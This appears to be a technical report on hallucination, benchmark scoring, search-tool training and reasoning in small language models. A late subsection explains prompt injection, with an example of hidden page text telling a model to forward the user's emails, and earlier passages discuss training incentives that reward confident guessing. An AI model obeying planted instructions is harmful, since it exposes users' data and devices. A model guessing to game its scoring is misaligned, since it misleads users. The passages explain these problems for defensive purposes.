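Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with the initial training on large amounts of text, when a model learns that a year usually follows the words "the school was founded in". If it hasn't learned the right year for a particular school, many years look equally plausible, and it will sometimes produce a false one. The researchers treat this as a classification problem, arguing that a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will generate some of each.

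Later training could teach the model to decline in such cases, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, while declining earns none. Guessing therefore pays even when *p* is tiny, and developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer costs λ points, the average result of a guess becomes

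*p* − λ(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it has a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of three points, it should be at least 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the creators of the main tests to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the reward for guessing in place everywhere else.

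Human preferences can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible made-up answer can then earn a higher reward than "I don't know."

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. But they define hallucination as any output that differs from the correct one, which would include "I don't know", so the proof doesn't rule out a model that nearly always declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong.

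### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalizes wrong answers to questions in law, health, business, software, the humanities and science. It adapts its scoring from SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test of short factual questions. The original test had 6,000 questions, and the current version, 1.1, has 3,000. Models have no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

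One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A second language model grades each response, and it would count "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain without checking a reliable source" as an abstention. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions, then

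- accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Artificial Analysis now calls the index the net score. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that a model got right. Here is an example with invented numbers, for two models that each receive 100 questions:

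| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% | −40 |
| B | 55 | 27 | 18 | 60% | +28 |

Model A's hallucination rate is a quarter higher than model B's, but it gives more than twice as many false answers. Model A fails to answer 80 questions correctly and gives false answers to three-quarters of them. Model B's rate is almost as high, but it has only 45 such questions. A person who uses both would notice an even bigger difference, because 67% of the answers model B gives are right, compared with 25% for model A.

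One weakness of the index is that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

### Current results

Artificial Analysis publishes the current results in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and on pages for individual models, such as *Gemma 4 26B A4B* and *Gemma 4 31B*. The table converts these results into answers per 100 questions. Wrong answers for the three open-weight models are calculated from each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. For Claude Fable 5.2, the number of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score.

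| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 | 24 | 59 | 29% | −6 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 18 | 70 | 11 | 86% | −52 |
| *Comparison:* Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 68 | 12 | 86% | −49 |
| *Frontier:* Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |

The three open-weight models have nearly the same accuracy, which fits Li's finding that size largely determines factual recall. But both Gemma models answer almost everything, and most of their answers are wrong. Gemma 4 26B A4B would give 70 false answers to 100 questions like these, compared with 24 from Qwen3.8-27B.

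Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Qwen3.8-27B when it doesn't know the answer. Its hallucination rate is about twice as high, but it gives half as many false answers because it knows much more. A higher hallucination rate didn't mean more false answers for its predecessor either. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43 on the earlier version of the test, so it got 24% of the questions wrong, as Qwen3.8-27B does now, but its hallucination rate was 73%.

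Some other models rarely guess. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have hallucination rates of 4%. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and on the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, at 1%. Models this small can answer few of the questions correctly, so they can keep their rates low only by declining most of them, which even a model that fits on a phone can evidently learn to do.

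Comparisons within model families show that changes in training can greatly reduce wrong answers without adding parameters. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on the index in the earlier version of the test, which means it answered at least 42% of the questions wrongly. Its successor Qwen3.8-27B, with the same number of parameters, gets 24% wrong. The change of test doesn't explain the improvement, since the newer version lowered scores by about 2 points on average. Artificial Analysis also attributed gains by Qwen's smallest 3.5 models to lower hallucination rates, with no comparable rise in accuracy.

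The smallest Gemma models scored better than the larger ones for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) lists −20 for E4B and −24 for E2B, compared with −48 for the 26B model. The phone-sized models are very unlikely to know more. If E4B answered at most 20% of the questions correctly, about as many as the 31B model does, then it answered at most 40% wrongly and declined or only partly answered at least 40%.

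Upgrading to a newer version can also bring more false answers without any gain in accuracy. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in its generation, matched its predecessor's accuracy of about 31%, but its hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%.

Qwen4-35B-A3B's overall index score of 25 doesn't show how many facts the model can recall or how often it guesses. The model's lookup table may raise its accuracy but wouldn't by itself make it decline to answer more often.

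The questions are meant to be so difficult that only an expert would know the answers, and Artificial Analysis has removed those that leading models find easy, so Qwen3.8-27B would get far more than 17% right on questions about capital cities or famous novels. But models in the test are told that it's better to decline than to be wrong. Few people give their model that instruction at home, and without it, models may well guess more often.

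A high score on science problems is a poor guide to factual recall. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8-27B 90.5% on GPQA Diamond and Gemma 4 26B A4B 79.2%, but Gemma's accuracy on AA-Omniscience is a point higher than Qwen's. Frontier systems have a similar imbalance. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 78% of the reasoning questions on HLE-Diamond and 58% of the knowledge questions.

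### Which facts go wrong

Obscure people are among the hardest subjects. Li asked models to name each computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper, a system or a co-author. The evidence matters because a model can often guess a plausible field. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably do this for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. A small model that confidently describes a local politician or a little-known author is probably making up at least part of the answer.

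The same questions suggest why models invent citations. A paper's title, authors and year form an arbitrary combination, and most papers appear in the training data only a few times. A model learns what titles in a field usually look like, so it can produce a convincing one for a paper that doesn't exist. Li gives a similar example about a Chinese hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges.

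Errors in dates and numbers are hard to notice because a near miss looks just like the right answer. A model may be able to give the century a museum opened but not the year, or a heating value for coal coke of roughly 25 million Btu per ton but nothing more precise. If the question demands an exact figure, the model may guess the remaining digits. Asking for a range or a century is safer when that is all the user needs.

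Recent events are missing from the training data. Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025, so the model has no information about who won an election in 2026 and may name the previous office-holder as the current one. AA-Omniscience hardly measures this, because fewer than 2% of the questions in its original version were about information that first became available in 2025.

Small models are probably also worse at facts documented mainly in smaller languages, since these appear less often in typical training data. The Artificial Analysis index is mainly in English, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can answer questions about Estonian history in Estonian. The effect likely varies by fact, and a well-known Estonian writer with articles in many languages may be an easier subject than an obscure American one.

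### Whether confidence is a useful warning

The results for Qwen3.8-27B suggest that it has some ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it answered 41 of every 100 questions and got 17 right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have had to be capable of answering about 42% of all the questions correctly, which is implausible because even Qwen3.8-Max has an accuracy of only about 31%. Qwen3.8-27B must therefore have declined mainly questions that it would have got wrong.

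Even when instructed to answer only if it was confident, the model got 58% of the answers it gave wrong. The figure was 79% for Gemma 4 26B A4B and about 13% for Claude Fable 5.2. When a small model answers an obscure question instead of declining, its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

A user could also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. That is weak support for trusting a small model's percentages on open questions, where it has to produce the answer itself. AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answers, so its results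 can't show whether those percentages are reliable.

Asking a second model is of limited help in checking an answer. Li found that related models give the same wrong answers about rare facts often enough that the overlap can reveal which models share an origin. If two Qwen models agree on a date, they may be making the same error, so an independent source is a much better check.

A model with a search tool may benefit more from declining questions it would get wrong than from storing a few extra facts. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates suit tool use, because a harness can send the questions they decline to a tool. Stored knowledge still helps with the search itself. For example, a model that doesn't recognise an abbreviation in the question may search for the wrong thing.

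## Questions answered with a search tool

With a search tool, a small model depends much less on facts stored in its weights. In *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B searched a fixed collection of 100,000 documents and answered 87% of hard research questions correctly, compared with 95% for GPT-5.4. On simple lookups, even models with 4 billion parameters can match much larger ones. The gap between small models and frontier systems widens when the collection is much bigger, and a model can find the right page and still give the wrong answer.

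### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks, "Which river flows through the city where the physicist Lise Meitner died?" Meitner died in Cambridge, England, so the answer is the Cam. She grew up in Vienna and is buried in the village of Bramley.

| Step | A successful attempt | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model calls the search tool | It associates Meitner with Vienna and answers "the Danube" |
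| Writing the query | "Lise Meitner place of death" | It limits the search to recent pages, which leaves out the biographies |
| Choosing pages | It opens a biography | It opens a page about meitnerium, the element named after her |
| Reading | It finds that she died in Cambridge, England | It takes the place of burial for the place of death |
| Combining | It searches for the river in Cambridge, England | It leaves out "England" and finds the Charles River, next to Cambridge, Massachusetts |
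| Stopping | It answers "the Cam" and cites both pages | It stops after one page and guesses the river, or searches until its context is full |

If none of the pages gave a place of death, the model should say that it couldn't find one.

Some of these errors are much harder to notice than others. A user might be suspicious of the answer "the Danube" if it came with no source, but "the Charles River" could come with links to two accurate web pages.

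### Training small models to search

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. The models could search Wikipedia several times per question and received three passages each time. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training maximised

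average reward − β × divergence from the original model,

where β controls how strongly the method discourages large changes to the model. The researchers computed the updates only from text the model had written, not from the passages it had retrieved. When they left out this precaution, the 7B model's average score was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

The tests used seven sets of questions. The table compares several versions of the 7B model on all seven, and separately on PopQA, whose questions ask for a single fact, and MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps to answer.

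| Version of the 7B model | PopQA | MuSiQue | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.0% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| Trained with the same questions, no search | 20.2% | 8.3% | 27.6% |
| Untrained, decides when to search | 13.1% | 5.8% | 20.6% |
| Untrained, one automatic search | 39.2% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| Trained to search | 45.7% | 19.6% | 43.1% |

On PopQA, a single automatic search with the user's question as the query produced most of the gain. On MuSiQue, it added less than 3 points, because a model often can't write the second query until it has read the results of the first. Letting the untrained model decide when to search worked worse than always searching once. The 3B model rose from 13.4% without search to 32.5% after training, a smaller gain than the 7B model's.

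Dao and Vu (2025), in *Jan-nano Technical Report*, trained Jan-nano by using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B with 10,325 questions from MuSiQue. They first rewarded both correct answers and well-formed tool calls, then mainly correct answers. With web search, the best version correctly answered 83.2% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The original Qwen3-4B scored 59.2% with the same kind of tools, so much of the gain came from learning to use them. Frontier systems of the time scored between 43% and 63% from memory.

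In one comparison with intermediate reasoning switched on, an 8B version scored lower than a 4B version on a sample of SimpleQA (62.2% versus 71.0%). The 8B version tended to add date filters to its searches. These removed the relevant results, and the model then made up an answer.

**Searching too rarely.** Very small models know the least, so they should search the most, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that they search less often than larger ones. The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate successful searches by Qwen3-32B. This helped only a little, partly because the larger model sometimes relied on facts that the smaller one didn't know. They then kept only the examples in which the larger model had looked everything up. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the 1.7B model's score rose from 42.3 before any training to 57.6. Qwen3-8B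 scored 58.2 and Qwen3-32B scored 60.3. (These scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.)

Liu and colleagues also had each model skip the search and answer from memory on the 10% of queries where it was most confident. Qwen3-32B lost only 0.6 points on HotpotQA, while the trained 1.7B model lost 15. The loss can exceed 10 points because the small model made about 2.5 searches per question, so skipping one search in ten can affect up to a quarter of the questions. With a phone-sized model, it is therefore safer for the harness to always run a search before the model answers a factual question.

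In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) copied about 32 million web pages to their own servers so that a 4B model could practise searching without the cost and delays of a live search engine. The model made 73 million tool calls during training. The researchers deleted the page they had based each question on, so the model had to find the answer elsewhere. They also kept only questions the current model answered correctly between one and seven times in eight attempts, because it learns little from questions it always or never gets right.

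The resulting model scored 71.3% on the text questions of GAIA, which combines web research with calculation and other work, compared with 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports 69.9% for an even smaller model. Not all recent training works this well. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes an 8B search model that scored far below the older Claude Sonnet 4 on GAIA, whereas LiteResearcher's 4B model slightly outscored Claude Sonnet 4.

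The next table includes Tongyi DeepResearch, a specialised search model right at the size limit, with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion active).

| Model | Parameters | Training | Test | Without search | With search, before training | With search, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 3B | Reinforcement learning | Seven question sets | 13.4% | 25.5% | 32.5% |
| Search-R1 | 7B | Reinforcement learning | Seven question sets | 18.1% | 20.6% | 43.1% |
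| Jan-nano-128k | 4B | Reinforcement learning | SimpleQA | – | 59.2% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, always searching | 1.7B | Imitating a 32B model | HotpotQA | – | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| LiteResearcher-4B | 4B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GAIA (text only) | – | – | 71.3% |
| *Comparison:* Tongyi DeepResearch | 30B | Synthetic research tasks | BrowseComp-Plus | 4.6% | – | 80.1% |

A dash means that the developers give no comparable score. Scores on different tests don't show which model is best. It is also hard to tell how much a search tool contributes without a score for the same model answering from memory. The contribution is clear for Tongyi DeepResearch, which got almost nothing right on BrowseComp-Plus without search.

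### Simple lookups and long searches

Small models come closest to large ones on questions that take only a few steps. In Dao and Vu's experiments, Jan-nano scored slightly higher on SimpleQA than a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with search, which scored 78.2%, though the two set-ups may have differed. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) compared an 8B model with the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same harness. On GAIA's easiest level, the 8B model scored 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 85%. The scores were 64% and 84% on the middle level, and 27% and 65% on the hardest, although the hardest level has only 26 questions.

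BrowseComp tests longer searches. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. According to *FALCA* (2026), a model often has to reword its queries repeatedly, combine facts from several pages, and rule out candidates that fit only some of the clues. LiteResearcher's 4B model, which had matched Tongyi DeepResearch on GAIA, scored 27.5% on a sample of these questions, while Tongyi scored 43.4% on the full test. The 4B model had a context of 64,000 tokens, and whenever that filled up, another model compressed each earlier step into one sentence, which may have removed details that mattered later.

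Models of Tongyi's size have improved quickly. In February 2026, *RE-TRAC* reported 53.0% on BrowseComp for one such model, and in July *SearchArt* listed 67.9% for another, MiroThinker-1.7. Frontier models still score much higher. Steel.dev lists 91.2% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

These scores are only roughly comparable because developers use different harnesses, as *Jais 3* (2026) points out. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) also warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs. A model may therefore answer correctly because it saw the answer in training or found it on a page about the test.

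Learning to search more often isn't enough for questions this hard. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 1.7B model that Liu and colleagues trained to look everything up scored 10.0, no better than the version that imitated the larger model (10.1). *CAFE* (2026) trained the older Qwen2.5-7B to search and raised its score on that test only from 4.4% to 7.7%.

### Separating the model from the search engine

When a model fails on the live web, the cause may be the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts BrowseComp to use a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. OpenAI's o3 proposed web pages that supported each answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking them and looking for missing ones. They confirmed that the pages contained everything needed to answer 830 questions, with about six documents per question. The rest of the collection consists of pages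 that look relevant but aren't.

A program called a retriever searches this collection. The simplest one in the study, BM25, looks for documents that contain the words in the query. The strongest, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converts queries and documents into lists of numbers and looks for similar lists, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words from the query.

Switching from BM25 to the stronger retriever raised gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 21.1% to 34.6% and GPT-5's from 55.9% to 70.1%, a gain of about 14 points for each. GPT-5 was about 35 points ahead with either retriever, so the choice of model mattered more in this comparison. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) also found large differences between retrievers and between versions of the collection in different languages.

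The number of searches also matters. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20B made about two searches per question and got 13.4% right. At high effort, it made 24 and got 34.6% right. On a home computer, high effort would make the wait for an answer noticeably longer.

Chen and colleagues then gave two models all the supporting documents directly. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B, which is slightly too large to count as small, answered 83.3%. When they had to search for themselves, they scored 35.4% and 10.4%, so Qwen3-32B had much more trouble finding the evidence than reading it. It made less than one search per question on average, despite being instructed to use the tool. In 50 of its 139 failures with the documents supplied, the text was too long for its context window. Without those cases, it would have failed on about 11% of the questions, compared with 6.5%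 for GPT-4.1.

Newer small models are far better at searching. The table shows the accuracy Vuong and colleagues measured with their best harness and, in brackets, the average number of searches per question.

| Collection | Documents | Questions | Qwen3.8-27B | *Comparison:* Tongyi DeepResearch | *Frontier:* GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,000 | 830 | 87.1% (5) | 80.1% (20) | 94.9% (17) |
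| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6 million | 232 | 34.1% (14) | 28.4% (35) | 51.3% (42) |
| BrowseComp-Plus-CM | 553 million | 57 | 35.1% (12) | 45.6% (32) | 68.4% (27) |

Qwen3.8-27B was 8 points behind GPT-5.4 on the smallest collection, 17 points behind on Wikipedia and 33 points behind on the largest. The 33-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points because that test has few questions. The questions also differ between collections, so size may not be the only reason the gap widens. Still, the web is far larger than any of these collections, so 87% is probably too high for similar questions on the open web.

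GPT-5.4 made two to three times as many searches as Qwen3.8-27B, which may explain part of its lead. But on Wikipedia, Tongyi DeepResearch searched more than twice as often as Qwen3.8-27B and got fewer answers right.

Long searches also need more memory than many home computers have. On BrowseComp-Wikipedia, Qwen3.8-27B's context reached a median peak of about 160,000 tokens. At 64 KB per token, the cache takes up 10.5 GB, which doesn't fit on a 24 GB graphics card alongside a 17 GB model. On BrowseComp-Plus, the median peak was only about 25,000 tokens, or 1.7 GB.

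### When the right page is in hand

Very small models often fail even when they have the evidence. Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and gave Qwen3-1.7B the evidence that the larger model had found. The small model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%. It still got a quarter wrong, though some of these errors may have come from gaps in the evidence that the larger model had filled from memory.

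**The model may answer from memory instead of the page.** Dao and Vu saw Jan-nano retrieve the right document and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. They also describe a typical failure in which the model stops reading when it reaches a familiar concept. In the Meitner example, it might stop at "Vienna".

Retrieved text can make answers worse. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tested Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models on judging biomedical claims, with and without retrieved text. Qwen3.5-27B did worse with the text under three of four prompt styles. With the simplest prompt, one of its two scores fell from 0.483 to 0.416. The phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B mostly did better with the text. Its best result on the same measure rose from 0.371 to 0.434, close to the 27B model's best result with retrieval, 0.448. The larger model may have already known more about the subject, so good passages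 helped it less and irrelevant ones did more harm.

This experiment tests whether a model's verdict is correct. Correctness differs somewhat from faithfulness, which requires each statement in an answer to follow from the retrieved text. If the correct answer is the Cam, most search tests would accept "the Cam, which is 69 kilometres long" even if no page gave the length. BrowseComp-Plus and SimpleQA grade only the final answer, so a model can score well on both and still add details that its sources don't support.

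**Wrong citations.** Chen and colleagues checked whether the models cited the right documents. With the stronger retriever, Qwen3-32B gave citations for 90% of the questions, but only 20% of the documents it cited were among those the annotators had confirmed as evidence, compared with 83% for GPT-5. Much of the difference arose because Qwen3-32B rarely found the right documents. Newer models that search better should also cite better, but a link under an answer is still weak evidence that the linked page supports it. Opening the page and looking for the exact fact is a quick check.

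**Conflicts between sources.** Two pages may give different dates for the same event, and a model that reads only the first won't notice. Some of the practice questions Qu and colleagues used for LiteResearcher require comparing independent sources, for example to find out whether a particular milk powder contains sugar. They don't report a separate score for this skill, so their results don't show how well the model handles disagreement. When a fact is contested, a user can ask for each source's answer before asking for a conclusion.

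A model should decline to answer if its searches find nothing, but the usual training gives it little reason to. In Search-R1, admitting failure earns zero reward, the same as a wrong answer, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised in ordinary tests. The 8B model whose date filters removed the relevant results guessed instead of declining.

However, training can make models more robust to failed searches. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of search results with failures, the untrained 1.7B model's score fell by 12.1 points, while the versions trained to look everything up lost only about 2. The trained models had probably learned to retry failed searches.

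A model's stated confidence is not a reliable warning of a wrong answer either. Chen and colleagues asked each model to give a percentage confidence with its answer and compared these figures with its accuracy. With the stronger retriever, the average gap was 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 28 for gpt-oss-20B at high effort and 60 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B got only 10% of the questions right, so it must have expressed high confidence in many wrong answers.

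### Instructions planted in web pages

Some pages contain text meant for the model rather than human readers. A recipe page might include, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the retrieved page and the user's request as tokens in the same context, and nothing in the model strictly separates information from commands.

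Models of every size sometimes obey such instructions, and larger ones aren't necessarily safer. A very small model may be unable to carry out a complicated malicious request that a stronger model could complete. But developers of frontier systems can train their models against these attacks and add filters to the services they run. A downloaded model has only the resistance it happened to gain in training, unless the harness adds more. A high score on BrowseComp-Plus isn't evidence of resistance, because the test measures only whether models find the right answers.

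Even a low failure rate can be a problem, because attackers can try many wordings on many pages. If a model followed 1% of planted instructions, and each attempt were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed.

The damage an instruction planted in a web page can do depends on the model's other tools. If the model can only search and answer, the instruction will usually cause nothing worse than a false answer, although it can also make the model leak private information through a search query or web address. If the model can also send emails, delete files or unlock the front door, a single malicious page can make it do so.

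It is safer to keep web reading separate from actions that involve private data or devices. The model can read the web in a conversation without access to either, and the harness can pass on only a limited result, such as a date or a temperature, after checking its format. Before any irreversible action, the harness should show the user the exact recipient, file or device and wait for approval. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because text planted in a web page may have influenced it.

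## Controlled tests of reasoning

A search tool can supply the facts for an answer, but the model still has to combine them correctly. On standard mathematics and science tests, the best small models score within a few points of the frontier systems of early 2026. Changing a problem's numbers or adding an irrelevant sentence lowers their accuracy somewhat, but no more than it does for some much larger models. They do far worse on certain long deductions, and they often calculate answers to questions that have none. On home hardware, they may also reason for so long that they reach the token limit before answering.

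### Scores on standard tests

The table combines percentages published by Google DeepMind and Qwen. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many fields.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
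|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 37.5 | 43.4 | 60.0 | 21.9 | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.5 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 33.1 | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.5 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 53.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 88.3 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 64.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 89.2 | – | – | 30.8 |
| *Comparison:* Gemma 4 31B | 89.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 74.4 | 19.5 |
| *Frontier:* Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 91.3 | – | – | 40.0 |

A dash means the developer gives no score. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February, so the gap to December's frontier systems is larger than the last row shows.

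Several of these tests no longer distinguish between good models. On AIME, the two largest Gemma models differ by 0.9 points, about a quarter of one problem in a 30-problem competition. Even models that fit on a phone can solve nearly all of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen3.5-4B solved about 96% of them in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (Mia and Amini, 2026). *HyperLogic* (2026) compared three frontier models on seven existing tests of reasoning in ordinary language, and their scores were within three points of each other on five. Small models still differ widely on BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam.

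Size matters a lot up to about 12 billion parameters, but newer generations also do better. The older Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8% on AIME 2026, half the score of Gemma 4 E4B. But Google ran the older model without a separate reasoning mode, so part of the improvement probably comes from longer reasoning.

### How small models learned to reason

Developers use two main methods to get such scores from small models. In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes worked solutions, and the developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce them. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position, training then reduces

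Σ *p*(teacher) × log(*p*(teacher) ÷ *p*(student)),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. This is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The student therefore gets information at every token, including about steps the teacher considered plausible but didn't take.

The other method is reinforcement learning, which also taught small models to search. It suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the final answers with little computation. In a common version, the model attempts a problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

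Reinforcement learning is seriously limited for a small model because it depends on the model sometimes finding a correct solution itself. If the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will include a success only about 8% of the time. In distillation, the student can learn from a teacher's solution even if it would never have found it. This helps explain why the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that distillation from strong teachers gave better results than reinforcement learning, with less training. Qwen gives no such comparison for Qwen3.8-27B, so it isn't clear how much each method contributed to that model's scores.

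Gains from reinforcement learning can also be narrow. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a 4B model on artificial logic problems. The model got 40% right on problems 28 steps deep, and of six much larger models, only Qwen3.5-397B did as well. But the larger models had no special training for these problems, and the paper describes the gain as specific to this kind of task.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

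A high score on a fixed set of problems may partly reflect contamination, so researchers alter the problems and test again. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, for which Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), they also found that adding a single clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%.

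A problem from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) can illustrate the error. Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. She raises $108. Now suppose the problem also mentions that ten of the muffins she sells are slightly smaller than the others. The answer is still $108, but a model might reason like this:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 muffins baked
2. 72 × ¾ = 54 muffins left after the donation
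3. 54 − 10 = 44 muffins, leaving out the small ones
4. 44 × $2 = $88

The third step is wrong. Its arithmetic is correct, but the problem doesn't call for that subtraction. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a model that has seen thousands of such problems may use the ten just because it appears.

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and nine languages. They used 248 problems and made five versions of each alteration. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English.

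| Model | Original problems | New names, irrelevant sentence | New numbers | New numbers, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 81.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.4 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 90.7 |
| *Comparison:* Qwen3 32B | 89.1 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| *Frontier:* GPT-5 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 88.0 |
| *Frontier:* Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 93.2 |

Qwen3.5-27B's score fell about 8 points on the hardest version of the test and GPT-5's fell about 9, so Qwen was no more fragile than the larger model. Gemma 3 27B's score fell 18 points. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered most models' scores by only a few points, far less than the worst drop in 2024.

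The new numbers reduced Gemma's performance more than the extra sentence did. Gemma may have memorised some of the original problems, or the new numbers may be harder to calculate with. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Xu and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step, but switched off the separate reasoning mode, or set it to the minimum where it couldn't be switched off. Today's Gemma 4 models would probably do better with that mode on.

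A model that is robust in English can be less so in other languages. When the numbers in the problems were changed and an irrelevant sentence was added, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy in Japanese fell from 87.5% to 72.1%, twice the loss in English. Larger models weren't always more robust either; in the Gemma 3 family, the 27B model lost a larger share of its accuracy than the 4B model.

### Longer deductions

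How hard a long deduction is for a small model depends on the kind of deduction. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on simple chains of rules ("if A then B", "if B then C" and so on), which they had to follow from one random symbol to the next. Most models could still do this at 128 steps. Even Gemma 4 E2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, got 19 of 20 chains right. If its errors were independent, that would be 99.96% accuracy per step. One 8B model got only 70% right, but with only 20 trials per model, the margins of error are wide.

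*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports much less encouraging results on yes-or-no questions generated from logic programs. The tested models included Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. Most models' accuracy declined sharply after a deduction depth of 10, and several approached the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16, while Claude Opus 4.7 dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. The frontier models handled somewhat longer deductions, but they also eventually failed, on text far shorter than their context windows.

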